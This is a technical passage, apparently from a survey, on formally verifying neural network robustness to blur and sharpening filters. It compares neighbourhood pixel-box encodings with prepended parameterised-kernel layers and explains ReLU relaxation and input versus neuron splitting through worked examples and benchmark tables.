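The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the output is at most U. Neither bound can be improved, as Brückner and Lomuscio explain. A kernel with a 1 at the position of the smallest value and 0 everywhere else returns L, and moving the 1 to the position of the largest value returns U. Splitting the weight between those two positions gives any value in between.

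Both conditions on the kernel are necessary. Duong and colleagues correctly describe the method as covering kernels whose values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Brückner and Lomuscio omit the requirement on the sum, and without it the bounds can fail. On a uniform row (6, 6, 6), the box contains only the row itself, but the kernel (1, 1, 1) turns the middle pixel into 18. Sharpening violates the requirement that values be nonnegative, and its negative entries can push a pixel outside the range of its neighbourhood. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's proof therefore does not cover sharpening, although they present their bounds as independent of the filter's coefficients and list enhancement among the attacks that interest them.

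### What a successful proof would cover

A single successful query would prove robustness to every averaging kernel of the chosen size, including box blur, motion blur at any angle, asymmetric blurs, and Gaussian blur cut off at the kernel's edge and rescaled to sum to 1. It would also cover every intermediate strength, because a mixture of two averaging kernels is an averaging kernel. The kernel never appears in the encoding, so it doesn't matter how the kernel depends on a physical quantity such as the width of the blur. A query for 5×5 kernels would also cover 3×3 kernels, because the 3×3 neighbourhood lies inside the 5×5 one.

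Some of these kernels shift the image instead of blurring it. A 3×3 kernel whose only nonzero entry is a 1 next to the centre shifts the image by one pixel, so a proof for size 3 also covers one-pixel shifts in all eight directions, apart from border effects. At size 9, the shifts can be up to four pixels.

The proof would also cover blurs that vary across the image. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* separates position-invariant perturbations, which apply one kernel everywhere, from position-varying ones, which use a matrix whose rows each sum to 1 and may all differ. The pixel box is exact for position-varying averaging. In any image in the box, each pixel's value lies between its L and U, so some averaging kernel produces it at that pixel. Such blurs are common in photographs, for example when a car moves in front of a still background or when only the foreground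 is in focus.

This method needs no predefined kernel, so it is more general than Duong and colleagues suggest in their comparison, which groups it with methods limited to interpolations of predefined kernels. Its weakness is instead that the perturbation set is so large that a proof rarely succeeds.

### The box in the running example

Take the row (0, 6, 0) and an arbitrary averaging kernel (a, b, c), so that a + b + c = 1. Every neighbourhood contains a 0 and the 6, so every pixel gets the range [0, 6]:

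| | First pixel | Middle pixel | Last pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the neighbourhood | 0, 6 | 0, 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Range in the box | [0, 6] | [0, 6] | [0, 6] |
| Actual output | 6c | 6b | 6a |
| Kernel that gives 6 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last row of the table shows the problem. Each pixel can reach 6, but only with a kernel that leaves the other two at 0. To produce the image (6, 6, 6), the filter would have to use three kernels at once. The black image (0, 0, 0) is also in the box, but it would need a = b = c = 0, which contradicts a + b + c = 1. Of the box's eight corners, a single averaging kernel can produce only (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). The images it can produce form the triangle between those three points, which has no volume.

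The first neuron has weights (1, 1, 1), so over the box its input ranges from 0 + 0 + 0 to 6 + 6 + 6, or [0, 18]. Over the filter's actual outputs, its input is 6a + 6b + 6c = 6, whatever the kernel. The second neuron has weights (1, −1, 1), so the box gives its input the range [−6, 12]. Its actual input is 6(a − b + c) = 6(1 − 2b), which ranges over [−6, 6]. The second neuron is unstable under both ranges, but the wider range doubles the area of its ReLU triangle from 18 to 36.

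A more precise verifier would not narrow [0, 18], because images in the box attain both endpoints. The error comes from the perturbation set, before the network's first layer. Branch and bound can remove looseness from relaxing ReLUs, but it must still account for every image in the box.

### The original experiment

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed ran DeepPoly, the bound propagation method described earlier, on their boxes. They used 50 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 colour photographs of objects and animals from CIFAR-10. For each network and filter size, they reported the fraction of correctly classified images that were verified.

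The networks were small even for 2022. The MNIST networks were four fully connected ones with 110 to 1,610 neurons and a convolutional one with max pooling and 13,798 neurons. The CIFAR-10 networks were three fully connected ones and a convolutional one with 53,938 neurons. The paper gives the filter sizes as 2×2 to 18×18, but in its results the smallest size is 3×3.

The best result was 30% (at most 15 images), for the convolutional MNIST network with a 3×3 filter. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the worst result at that size was 0%. Convolutional networks did better than fully connected ones, especially for filters up to 13×13, and larger fully connected networks did worse than smaller ones. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed concluded that convolutional networks are more robust to filtering and that added complexity often harms robustness.

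The data don't establish either conclusion. DeepPoly is incomplete, so the network may still be robust on an image that DeepPoly fails to verify. Its relaxation error also tends to build up from layer to layer, which alone could lower the deeper networks' scores.

Scores were higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Mziou-Sallami and Adjed attribute to the larger images and richer texture. They may also be higher because each interval in the box is as wide as the contrast in its neighbourhood. MNIST's white strokes on a black background have the highest contrast possible. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually much more alike, so their intervals are narrower.

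### The 2025 reimplementation

The original experiment did not show whether the proofs failed because DeepPoly was too loose or because the boxes contained misclassified images. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) mostly settled this when they reimplemented the method as a baseline for their own. They used Venus, a verifier that can split problems and also runs attacks to look for counterexamples. They chose neuron splitting over input splitting because the box has so many dimensions, and they limited each query to 1,800 seconds.

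Three of their four benchmarks came from the annual verification competition. The first, mnist_fc, has three fully connected digit classifiers. The other two use CIFAR-10: oval21 has three convolutional networks, and sri_resnet_a has a residual network trained on adversarial examples. They trained the fourth themselves, a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, also on CIFAR-10. Venus verified nothing on any of them:

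| Benchmark | Instances | Verified, any size | Unsafe at size 3 | Unsafe at size 5 | Unsafe at size 7 | Unsafe at size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| resnet18 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| oval21 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| sri_resnet_a | 72 | 0 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 72 |

Of the 788 queries, 784 were unsafe and four timed out. Three of the four must also be unsafe, because a counterexample in a small box is also in every larger one. Two of these are mnist_fc queries at sizes 7 and 9, and all 45 mnist_fc instances were already unsafe at size 3. The third is an sri_resnet_a query at size 7, whose instance was already unsafe at size 5. Only the sri_resnet_a query that timed out at size 3 remains undecided.

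The counterexamples were also easy to find. At size 3, the 45 mnist_fc queries took 70 seconds in total. Brückner and Lomuscio attribute the failure to loose bounds and high dimensionality. Loose bounds can explain a timeout but not a counterexample, which is a concrete image that the network misclassifies. Almost every failure here therefore comes from the size of the set, and a better verifier would not remove it.

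These results don't contradict the original 30%, since the networks and images were different. The reimplementation did not include the small convolutional MNIST network that achieved the 30%.

### Counterexamples that no single kernel produces

An unsafe result proves that the network misclassifies some image in the box, but that image may not be one that blurring can produce. In the running example, suppose a classifier is correct whenever the first neuron's output exceeds 5. Every averaging kernel gives 6, so the classifier is robust to all of them. A complete verifier working on the box would still report unsafe, and could return the black image as a counterexample.

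The same thing can happen with real digits. If a digit's strokes are at most two pixels wide, every stroke pixel has a black pixel in its 3×3 neighbourhood, so the lower bound is 0 everywhere and the box contains an all-black image. With a size-5 filter, the same is true of strokes up to four pixels wide. A classifier gives the black image only one label, so the query is unsafe for digits of every other class, however good the network is.

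No averaging kernel could produce that black image. If the digit has a black margin at least as wide as the kernel's reach, the kernel spreads each pixel's whole brightness over the pixels around it in shares that sum to 1, so the total brightness of the image stays the same, as in the running example.

Even without such extremes, blurred images make up a vanishingly small part of the box. A 3×3 averaging kernel has nine entries with a fixed sum, so eight numbers determine it, and the images such kernels can produce from one input form a set of at most eight dimensions. The box can have up to 784 dimensions for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. An attack that changes each pixel separately has practically no chance of ending on a blurred image unless it is designed to find one.

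Brückner and Lomuscio also used a parameterised kernel to test the same 197 instances against 3×3 box blur alone, at every strength from none to full, and Venus verified 152 of them. So for at least 151 instances, the network misclassifies some image in the pixel box but classifies every box-blurred version of the original correctly. Some of the counterexamples could still come from another averaging kernel, such as a shift, and Brückner and Lomuscio note that counterexamples from the baseline can be difficult to interpret.

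A counterexample Y is a real blur of the image X if some non-negative kernel K with entries summing to 1 satisfies X ∗ K = Y. For size 3, checking this means solving a linear program with nine unknowns and one equation per pixel, which a standard solver can do almost instantly. If there is no solution, Y does not come from a single averaging kernel, but the original query remains open because another image in the box might be both a real blur and misclassified.

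## Writing a blur as a linear layer before the network

The pixel box fails because it treats pixels as independent, although one kernel changes them together. Brückner and Lomuscio preserve this dependence by treating the kernel, rather than the image, as the unknown. They fix the image, choose one filter, such as a 45° motion blur, and vary only its strength z. Each pixel of the blurred image is then an affine function of z, so the blur can be written as a layer without an activation function and placed before the network's first layer.

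### Convolving a fixed image with a variable kernel

A parameterised kernel is a kernel whose entries are affine functions of one or more bounded variables z₁, …, zₘ. As a matrix, it is

K(z) = A₁z₁ + … + Aₘzₘ + B.

Each Aᵢ contains the rates at which the entries change with zᵢ, and B contains their values when every variable is 0. The theorem behind the encoding is that, for a fixed image X,

X ∗ K(z) = (X ∗ A₁)z₁ + … + (X ∗ Aₘ)zₘ + X ∗ B.

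To prove it, write out one output pixel using the definition of convolution:

Σ X[i + a, j + b] · (A₁[a, b]z₁ + … + Aₘ[a, b]zₘ + B[a, b])

The variables are the same at every offset, so after multiplying out, the terms that contain z₁ add up to z₁ times Σ X[i + a, j + b] · A₁[a, b]. This sum is the pixel of X ∗ A₁ at (i, j). The other variables work the same way, and the terms without a variable add up to the pixel of X ∗ B at (i, j). Zero padding doesn't change this, because the padding pixels are constants too.

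The right-hand side contains only convolutions of a known image with known matrices, so a verifier needs m + 1 ordinary convolutions, which any machine learning library can compute. The encoding is linear only if the image is fixed. If the pixels could also vary, the coefficient of each zᵢ would be unknown, and the result would contain bilinear terms.

### From a kernel to a layer

For a filter with a single strength variable, the procedure is:

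1. Choose the target kernel P, which is the filter at full strength.
2. Solve for A and B so that K(0) is the identity kernel and K(1) is P.
3. Arrange the input vector as an image, and convolve each colour channel with A and, separately, with B.
4. Flatten the two results into vectors r_A and r_B.
5. Prepend a layer that computes r_A · z + r_B and passes the result to the original network.
6. Bound z, for example by 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and run a verifier on the extended network.

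For a 32×32 colour image, the new layer has 3,072 weights and 3,072 biases, whatever the size of the kernel. Computing them takes about half a million multiplications for a 9×9 kernel, which is negligible compared with the verification. With m variables, the weights form a 3,072×m matrix.

The image is now stored in the weights of the prepended layer, and the only input to the extended network is z. Each pair of image and kernel therefore needs its own prepended layer, while the rest of the network stays the same. The upper bound on z sets the strongest filter the proof covers. For example, 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.4 covers every strength up to 40% of the way from the identity kernel to the target.

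The encoding itself adds no error. If the original first layer computes Wx + b, the two layers combine into a single affine map:

(W r_A)z + (W r_B + b)

The first approximation comes at the first unstable ReLU, as it would for any other perturbation set.

### Kernels for motion blur, box blur and sharpening

Each kernel entry has the form p(z) = az + b. It must match the identity kernel at z = 0 and the target kernel P at z = 1, so b = p(0) and a = p(1) − p(0). For the whole kernel, B is the identity kernel and A = P − B.

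Take the 3×3 motion blur at 45°. The centre entry falls from 1 to 1/3, so it is 1 − 2z/3. The two other entries on the diagonal from top right to bottom left rise from 0 to 1/3, so each is z/3. The remaining six are always 0. Box blur and sharpen follow in the same way:

| | Motion blur, 45° | Box blur | Sharpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 0, z/3 | z/9, z/9, z/9 | 0, −z/4, 0 |
| Middle row | 0, 1 − 2z/3, 0 | z/9, 1 − 8z/9, z/9 | −z/4, 1 + z, −z/4 |
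| Bottom row | z/3, 0, 0 | z/9, z/9, z/9 | 0, −z/4, 0 |

For any odd size s, motion blur spreads the weight evenly over the s entries of a line in the s × s kernel, and box blur spreads it over all s² entries. Brückner and Lomuscio also use motion blur at three other angles, which changes only the line. The line is the other diagonal at 135°, the middle column at 0°, and the middle row at 90°. A "0°" blur in their results therefore smears the image vertically, not horizontally.

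For sharpening, they took the 3×3 kernel from the graphics literature and extended it to larger sizes themselves. They place the negative entries in a diamond around the centre and, for simplicity, give them all the same value. That value depends on how many there are. Let n = (s − 1)/2. Each of the four corners outside the diamond has n zeros in its outermost row, n − 1 in the next, and so on down to one, which makes n(n + 1)/2. The four corners together have

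2n(n + 1) = (s² − 1)/2

zeros. This is exactly half of the entries other than the centre, so the other half are negative: 4 entries at size 3, 12 at size 5, 24 at size 7 and 40 at size 9. (The paper's row-by-row rule leaves out one zero on each side in the rows above the centre, but its 5×5 diagram and its count are correct.)

The general formulas for odd s are:

| | Centre entry | Each other non-zero entry | Number of other non-zero entries |
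|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 1 − (1 − 1/s)z | z/s | s − 1 |
| Box blur | 1 − (1 − 1/s²)z | z/s² | s² − 1 |
| Sharpen | 1 + z | −2z/(s² − 1) | (s² − 1)/2 |

The filter in the sharpen row compares each pixel with the average of the other pixels in its diamond and adds z times the difference.

### Why the entries always sum to 1

The identity kernel and all of these target kernels are normalised. The kernels in between need to be normalised too, or the perturbation set would mix blurring with brightening or darkening.

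Let S(z) be the sum of the entries of K(z). A sum of affine functions is affine, so its values at 0 and 1 determine it completely:

S(z) = S(0) + z(S(1) − S(0)) = 1 + z(1 − 1) = 1

Brückner and Lomuscio prove this by contradiction. If the sum rose above 1 between the two ends, it would have to increase and then decrease, but an affine function has a constant slope. The direct calculation also shows that the result holds for z outside [0, 1]. The result is equivalent to the entries of A summing to 0. For the 3×3 box blur, these entries are −8/9 at the centre and 1/9 in the other eight positions.

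A normalised kernel can still have negative entries. The blur kernels are non-negative at both ends of the strength range and therefore at every strength in between, so the blurred pixels stay in the valid range. The sharpen kernel has negative entries whenever z is above 0, so it can push pixels out of that range. The prepended layer doesn't clip these values, so the proof covers unclipped images, which can differ from what a camera or an image editor would save.

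### Even kernel sizes

An identity kernel has a 1 at its centre, but a kernel of even size has no centre entry. Its middle falls on the corner where four entries meet. Brückner and Lomuscio approximate the identity by giving each of these four entries the value 1/4. (The main text of their paper gives 1/2, which would double the brightness. The appendix has the correct value.)

For even-sized kernels, a 2×2 box blur approximates the identity. In the kernel for box blur, for instance, the four middle entries are 1/4 + (1/s² − 1/4)z and all others are z/s². At z = 0 the network therefore already receives a slightly blurred image, and the original may not be in the perturbation set at all. The effect is less visible at high resolution but can be noticeable on a 32×32 image. Brückner and Lomuscio derive the even-sized kernels for completeness and leave them out of their experiments.

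Putting the 1 in one of the four middle positions would give an exact identity if the output is aligned with that position, but the kernel would then be lopsided, and the full blur would shift the image by half a pixel.

### The encoding in the running example

The image is (0, 6, 0) and the target kernel is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The matrices are therefore B = (0, 1, 0) and A = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The two convolutions give

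X ∗ A = (2, −4, 2) and X ∗ B = (0, 6, 0),

so the prepended layer computes

x(z) = (2z, 6 − 4z, 2z).

At z = 0 this is the original image, and at z = 1 it is the fully blurred row (2, 2, 2). The three pixel values always add up to 6.

Combining this layer with the network's first layer gives the two neuron inputs directly. The first is 2z + (6 − 4z) + 2z = 6 at every strength. The second is 2z − (6 − 4z) + 2z = 8z − 6, which ranges from −6 to 2. The pixel box gave [0, 18] and [−6, 12] for these inputs.

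Part of this improvement comes from considering one filter instead of all averaging filters, and part comes from the shared variable. To see the shared variable's effect, suppose the verifier keeps only each pixel's range under this blur: [0, 2], [2, 6] and [0, 2]. The second neuron's range is still [−6, 2], but the first neuron's widens from the single value 6 to [2, 10]. Interval propagation through the prepended layer also loses the dependence between pixels, so the verifier needs to propagate linear expressions in z or merge the two affine layers first.

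### A straight line between two images

Since A = P − B and B is the identity kernel, the prepended layer computes

x(z) = X + z(P ∗ X − X) = (1 − z)X + z(P ∗ X).

This is a weighted average of the sharp image and the filtered one. If each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, the perturbation set is the segment between the two points. Any other affine kernel with a single variable also gives a segment, because r_A · z + r_B is the equation of a line. The segment is one-dimensional, whatever the size of the image.

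Each image on the segment is a cross-fade between the sharp image and the blurred one, so at z = 0.5 every pixel is halfway between its sharp and blurred values. A real blur of half the width usually lies off the segment. Segments for different kernels generally share only their starting point, the sharp image. A proof for the 5×5 box blur therefore does not cover the 3×3 box blur, although a proof for the 5×5 pixel box would. Brückner and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method is less general and needs a separate run for each kernel.

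In exchange, a counterexample is easy to interpret. It is a strength z, so anyone can apply the filter at that strength, look at the image and run the network on it. The all-black image that makes verification fail with the pixel box can't appear here unless the filter produces it.

If z is negative, the line continues past the sharp image to X + |z|(X − P ∗ X). This adds the detail that the blur would have removed, a form of sharpening called unsharp masking. A single query with z between −1 and 1 could therefore cover both a blur and the matching sharpening filter, though pixel values could again leave the valid range.

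The verifier also benefits because the set is a straight segment. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that if one pass of a verifier based on linear relaxation shows that the network classifies a set of images correctly, the proof also covers the set's convex hull, meaning every weighted average of its images. Rotating an image traces a curve through pixel space, and the hull of a long stretch of that curve can contain images that belong to another class. One pass over the whole stretch must then fail, even if the network classifies every rotated image correctly. A segment is its own convex hull, so a blur in this encoding doesn't have that problem.

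### Several target kernels

Brückner and Lomuscio use one variable in all their kernels, but the theorem allows more. With target kernels P₁, …, Pₘ, the natural choice is Aᵢ = Pᵢ − B, which gives the image

(1 − z₁ − … − zₘ)X + z₁(P₁ ∗ X) + … + zₘ(Pₘ ∗ X).

If every zᵢ is at least 0 and their sum is at most 1, all the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the perturbation set is exactly the convex hull of the sharp image and the m filtered images. With two kernels, this is a triangle. One side contains mixtures of only the two filtered images, and the other two sides connect the sharp image to each filtered image.

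The limit on the sum is essential. Suppose the verifier only accepts a separate interval for each variable, so that z₁ and z₂ can both be 1. In the running example, let the second target kernel be the one-sided blur (1/2, 1/2, 0), which turns (0, 6, 0) into (0, 3, 3). At z₁ = z₂ = 1, the layer produces

(2, 2, 2) + (0, 3, 3) − (0, 6, 0) = (2, −1, 5),

which has a negative pixel. The triangle has become a parallelogram, and half of it consists of images outside the intended set. A proof over the parallelogram is still valid for the triangle, but a counterexample may be spurious. ImageStars and general-purpose solvers accept the inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 directly. With intervals alone, one can limit each variable to 1/m, which stays inside the hull but covers only part of it.

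*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives a related reason for using only one variable. If several variables control the kernel's values separately, they may break constraints such as the values summing to 1, which can lead to spurious counterexamples. This is true of entries that vary independently, but mixing whole kernels avoids part of the problem. The entries of each Pᵢ − B sum to 0, so the kernel's entries sum to 1 for any values of the variables. The kernel's entries can still be negative, as in (5/6, −1/6, 1/3), the kernel behind (2, −1, 5).

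### The same layer for speech and heart signals

The tool introduced in that paper, VeriS, reaches the same layer by a shorter route. It interpolates between the two images, or signals, instead of between two kernels:

z(P ∗ x) + (1 − z)x = z(P ∗ x − x) + x

The weights of the layer are P ∗ x − x and the biases are x. This takes one convolution instead of two and needs no identity kernel, so z = 0 returns the exact input even if P has an even size. With only one variable, the encoding depends little on convolution because the layer needs just two fixed signals. P ∗ x could be replaced by the output of a nonlinear filter, such as a median filter, and the proof would then cover the linear blends of x and that output.

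In the earlier echo example, the filter turned (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 2.5, 4, 3). The weights are therefore (0, 0.5, 1, −1), and the layer computes

(1, 2 + 0.5z, 3 + z, 4 − z).

As z increases, the sum of the kernel's entries rises from 1 to 1.5. This suits an echo, which adds sound, and the theorem does not require normalised kernels.

VeriS applies the layer to recordings as well as images. One group of networks recognises spoken commands from about one second of audio (4,000 samples). Another sorts electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity and have 2,714 samples each, into four rhythm classes. The filters for recordings are echo, low-pass and high-pass. A low-pass filter smooths a signal, much as a blur smooths an image, and a high-pass filter keeps the rapid changes. The filter for images is motion blur. The VeriS paper describes it as the first framework for properties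 of this kind, although Brückner and Lomuscio had already published the layer for images.

VeriS writes the perturbation as a fully connected layer because every verifier supports such layers, while some do not accept multiplication and addition as separate operations. The layer adds no activation functions, so the verifier has no new ReLUs to relax.

Time-warping, the paper's other type of perturbation, requires a much larger network than a filter does. It speeds a recording up in some places and slows it down in others, so the weight of each input sample in each output sample depends nonlinearly on z. VeriS computes each weight with three ReLUs. For 4,000 samples, that makes 3 · 4,000² = 48 million ReLUs, which matches the size the paper reports for the extended speech networks. With a filter instead of a time-warp, those networks have 41,000 neurons.

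### Earlier versions of the idea

The linear treatment of an unknown kernel goes back at least to Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They wanted perturbations more natural than independent pixel changes, so they searched for the smallest blur that would make a digit classifier fail. The 25 entries of their 5×5 kernel were variables between 0 and 1 that summed to 1. Since the image was fixed, each blurred pixel was a linear expression in these entries. They added these expressions to a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, used here to indicate whether each ReLU is active.

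The resulting perturbation set is a polytope, the convex hull of 25 copies of the original image, each shifted by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically. This is because any averaging kernel is a weighted average of kernels with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The kernel has 24 free parameters, while the image has 784 pixels.

Tjeng and Tedrake also computed the minimum and maximum of each pixel's neighbourhood, which Mziou-Sallami and Adjed later used as their whole encoding. In the 2017 version, these bounds only helped the solver, and the kernel variables still linked the pixels. On a network with 72 hidden neurons, the median solving time was 4.9 seconds for blurs and 1,116 seconds for independent pixel changes. A small fraction of the digits were robust to every 5×5 blur. MIPVerify, the software that came from this work, has a built-in option for the blur.

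Prepended layers developed separately, for changes in colour, lighting and geometry. Brückner and Lomuscio call them a popular idea that they borrowed, and cite examples from 2018 onwards. Mohapatra and colleagues built such layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. Their layer for brightness and contrast replaces a pixel x with

v = (1 + c)x + d

and then clips v to the range from 0 to 1. The contrast part is a parameterised kernel of size 1×1, whose only entry is 1 + c. The clipping takes two ReLUs per pixel, as ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). The same step could follow a sharpening layer to keep its output in the valid range, though some of those ReLUs might be unstable and need relaxing.

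Mohapatra and colleagues compared their layers with a baseline that turned each change into separate pixel ranges. On a colour wheel of length 6, the average hue shift they could certify for a six-layer CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.028 with the better version of the baseline and 0.347 with the prepended layer. Both used the same verifier and network, so the improvement came from the encoding.

Rotation was much harder because each pixel's weight is a strongly nonlinear function of the angle. Good results on digits and CIFAR-10 would have required splitting the range of angles into about 40,000 parts, so Mohapatra and colleagues developed a way for many parts to share one set of relaxations.

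Researchers took longer to put blur in this form. Brückner and Lomuscio report that Paterson and colleagues (2021) encoded haze, contrast and blur in their tool DeepCert, but ran formal verification only for haze and relied on testing for contrast and blur.

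## Bounding the network over a few kernel variables

The prepended layer encodes the blur exactly, so any looseness in the final bounds comes from how the verifier handles the network after it. With only one or a few input variables, the verifier can keep this looseness small by accounting for how changes in different pixels cancel inside a neuron, and by splitting the variables' range and bounding each piece separately.

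### The range of a first-layer neuron

Suppose each variable ranges over an interval with a known centre and radius, and let ρ be the vector of radii. A strength between 0 and 1 has centre 1/2 and radius 1/2. The prepended layer computes Ãz + B̃, where the columns of Ã are the flattened convolutions X ∗ A₁, …, X ∗ Aₘ, and the network's first layer has weights W₁. The verifier can calculate the radius of each first-layer neuron's input in two ways:

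- merging the two affine layers first: |W₁Ã|ρ
- going through a pixel box: |W₁||Ã|ρ

The bars again denote entrywise absolute values. The merged formula is exact because each neuron's input is an affine function of z, with coefficients given by W₁Ã, and the variables can all reach their limits at once. The box formula first computes a separate radius for each pixel, |Ã|ρ, and then treats the pixels as varying independently.

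For one neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ and one variable that changes the pixels at rates a₁, …, aₙ, the merged radius is |w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ|ρ and the box radius is (|w₁a₁| + … + |wₙaₙ|)ρ. By the triangle inequality, the merged radius is never larger than the box radius, and the two are equal only if no two of the products wᵢaᵢ have opposite signs.

In the running example, the rates are (2, −4, 2) and ρ = 1/2:

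| | Neuron (1, 1, 1) | Neuron (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 2, −4, 2 | 2, 4, 2 |
| Radius after merging | 0 | 4 |
| Range after merging | 6 exactly | [−6, 2] |
| Radius through the box | 4 | 4 |
| Range through the box | [2, 10] | [−6, 2] |

The box here is the narrowest possible one, with each pixel's exact range under this particular blur.

How much a neuron benefits depends on what it detects. Away from the border, a blur preserves total brightness, so it barely changes the output of a neuron that adds up brightness. A neuron that responds to exactly the contrast the blur removes, like (1, −1, 1) on this image, gets no benefit. Most neurons are in between. If the n products all had the same size and random signs, the size of their sum would typically grow with √n, and the sum of their absolute values with n. The box radius would then be about 6.5 times the average merged radius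 for a 3×3 filter on a colour image (27 inputs), and about 35 times for a neuron connected to 784 pixels. Real weights and images are not random, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

The verifier keeps this advantage in later layers if it still expresses its bounds in terms of z. With one variable, each bound has the form pz + q, so a neuron's lower and upper bounds take four numbers in total, whatever the size of the image.

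### Relaxing and splitting a single ReLU

The second neuron's input is 8z − 6, which ranges from −6 to 2, so the neuron is unstable. Its output is 0 up to z = 0.75 and then rises to 2. The standard upper line for l = −6 and u = 2 is

y ≤ 2((8z − 6) + 6)/8 = 2z.

This line is exact at both ends of the range and loosest at the kink, z = 0.75, where it allows an output of 1.5 although the true output is 0.

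Cutting the range at z = 0.5 reduces the error. On the left half, the input runs from −6 to −2, so the neuron is always off and needs no relaxation. On the right half, the input runs from −2 to 2, the upper line becomes 4z − 2, and the error at z = 0.75 falls to 1. A further cut at z = 0.75 removes the error completely.

The error at the kink is |l|u/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the width u − l. On the right half, the kink is in the middle, where the error is largest for a given width, so halving the range reduced the error by only a third. Further halving lowers this limit. For a first-layer neuron with one variable, at most one piece has the kink in its interior, and the relaxation is exact on all the others.

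To see how this leads to a proof, add a third neuron with weights (0, 1, 0). Its input is the middle pixel, 6 − 4z, which is always positive. Suppose the margin between the correct class and its only rival is

ReLU(8z − 6) + (6 − 4z) − 2.5.

A lower bound on the margin needs a lower line for the ReLU, and the verifier picks y ≥ 0:

| Strengths | Second neuron | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
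| 0 to 1 | Relaxed | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | Off | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Relaxed | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Off | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | On | 0.5 |

The bound over the full range is negative, so the verifier splits the range in half. It proves the left half but not the right, so it splits the right half again and proves both quarters. The three proved pieces cover every strength from 0 to 1. If the margin had been negative somewhere, the verifier would have kept splitting around that strength until it found a counterexample.

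A verifier that optimises the slope of the lower line could have done this in one pass. With α = 1/2, the line is y ≥ 4z − 3, and the margin bound is 0.5 at every strength. In a deep network, usually no choice of slopes is enough, and strong verifiers combine slope optimisation with splitting.

### Input splitting and neuron splitting

Input splitting divides the range of z into smaller pieces. Each piece is an ordinary query, so any verifier can run it, and the pieces can run in parallel. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing every variable's range into ten parts gives 10 pieces with one variable, 100 with two, and 10³⁰⁷² for a pixel box around a 32×32 colour image.

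Neuron splitting picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0, so the ReLU is linear in each. The method doesn't depend on the number of input variables, so it is the usual choice for pixel noise, but k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ subproblems.

With one variable, splitting a first-layer neuron splits the input range exactly at that neuron's kink. The second neuron's condition 8z − 6 ≥ 0 means z ≥ 0.75, so the range is split at 0.75. In deeper layers, a neuron's input is a nonlinear function of z, so the verifier has to keep the condition as an extra constraint. Most combinations of conditions are also impossible. For example, ten first-layer neurons can cut the range of z in at most ten places, so at most 11 of their 1,024 on-off combinations can occur. With neuron splitting, the verifier may still spend time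 ruling out the others.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives a direct comparison. It ran α,β-CROWN in both modes on its filter queries, along with NeuralSAT, which chooses the kind of splitting itself. The percentages are queries that ended with either a proof or a counterexample:

| | Low-pass | Echo | High-pass | Blur, 0° | Blur, 45° | Blur, 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
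| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | 95 | 90 | 95 | 77 | 81 | 77 |
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splitting | 39 | 20 | 34 | 65 | 70 | 67 |
| NeuralSAT | 93 | 89 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 96 |

The two α,β-CROWN rows come from running the same tool on the same queries, so the difference between them comes from the splitting. That difference is very large for the speech and heart recordings and much smaller for images. NeuralSAT's lead on images shows that results depend on more than the choice between the two splitting modes.

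### What one pass cannot prove

Splitting is sometimes necessary no matter how good the relaxation is. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a single pass must fail if the convex hull of the perturbation set contains a misclassified image. A linear blur doesn't have this problem at the input, because its perturbation set there is a line segment, which is already convex.

But the segment doesn't stay straight. In the extended example, as z goes from 0 to 1, the outputs of the second and third neurons move from (6, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (2, 2). The hull of this path includes (4, 1), which no blur strength produces. Applying the theorem to the layers after the first ReLU means that a single pass must also prove the property at (4, 1). If those layers give the wrong answer there, the pass fails even though the network classifies every blurred image correctly. The path is straight on each side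 of z = 0.75, so splitting there removes this particular problem.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that splitting into a few pieces was sufficient for their colour perturbations. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, splitting raised the average certified hue shift from 0.347 to 0.974. A grid search first found errors at an average shift of 1.456, so the true limit is between 0.974 and 1.456. For lightness, splitting raised the certified change from 0.047 to 0.244, which leaves little room for improvement because the grid search gave 0.263. The running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

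Salman and colleagues showed that a better way of solving the relaxed problem can't replace splitting if the method relaxes each neuron separately. Some verifiers work with the Lagrangian dual, which penalizes constraint violations instead of enforcing the constraints. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the best bound from the dual equals the best bound from the triangle relaxation, even if the dual starts from the original, unrelaxed problem. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to relax several neurons together or split the problem.

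Splitting overcomes the barrier because each piece has narrower ranges and so smaller triangles. A pixel box has too many dimensions for splitting to narrow all the ranges, but with one strength variable, a hundred cuts make each piece about a hundred times shorter.

### Exact enumeration along a segment

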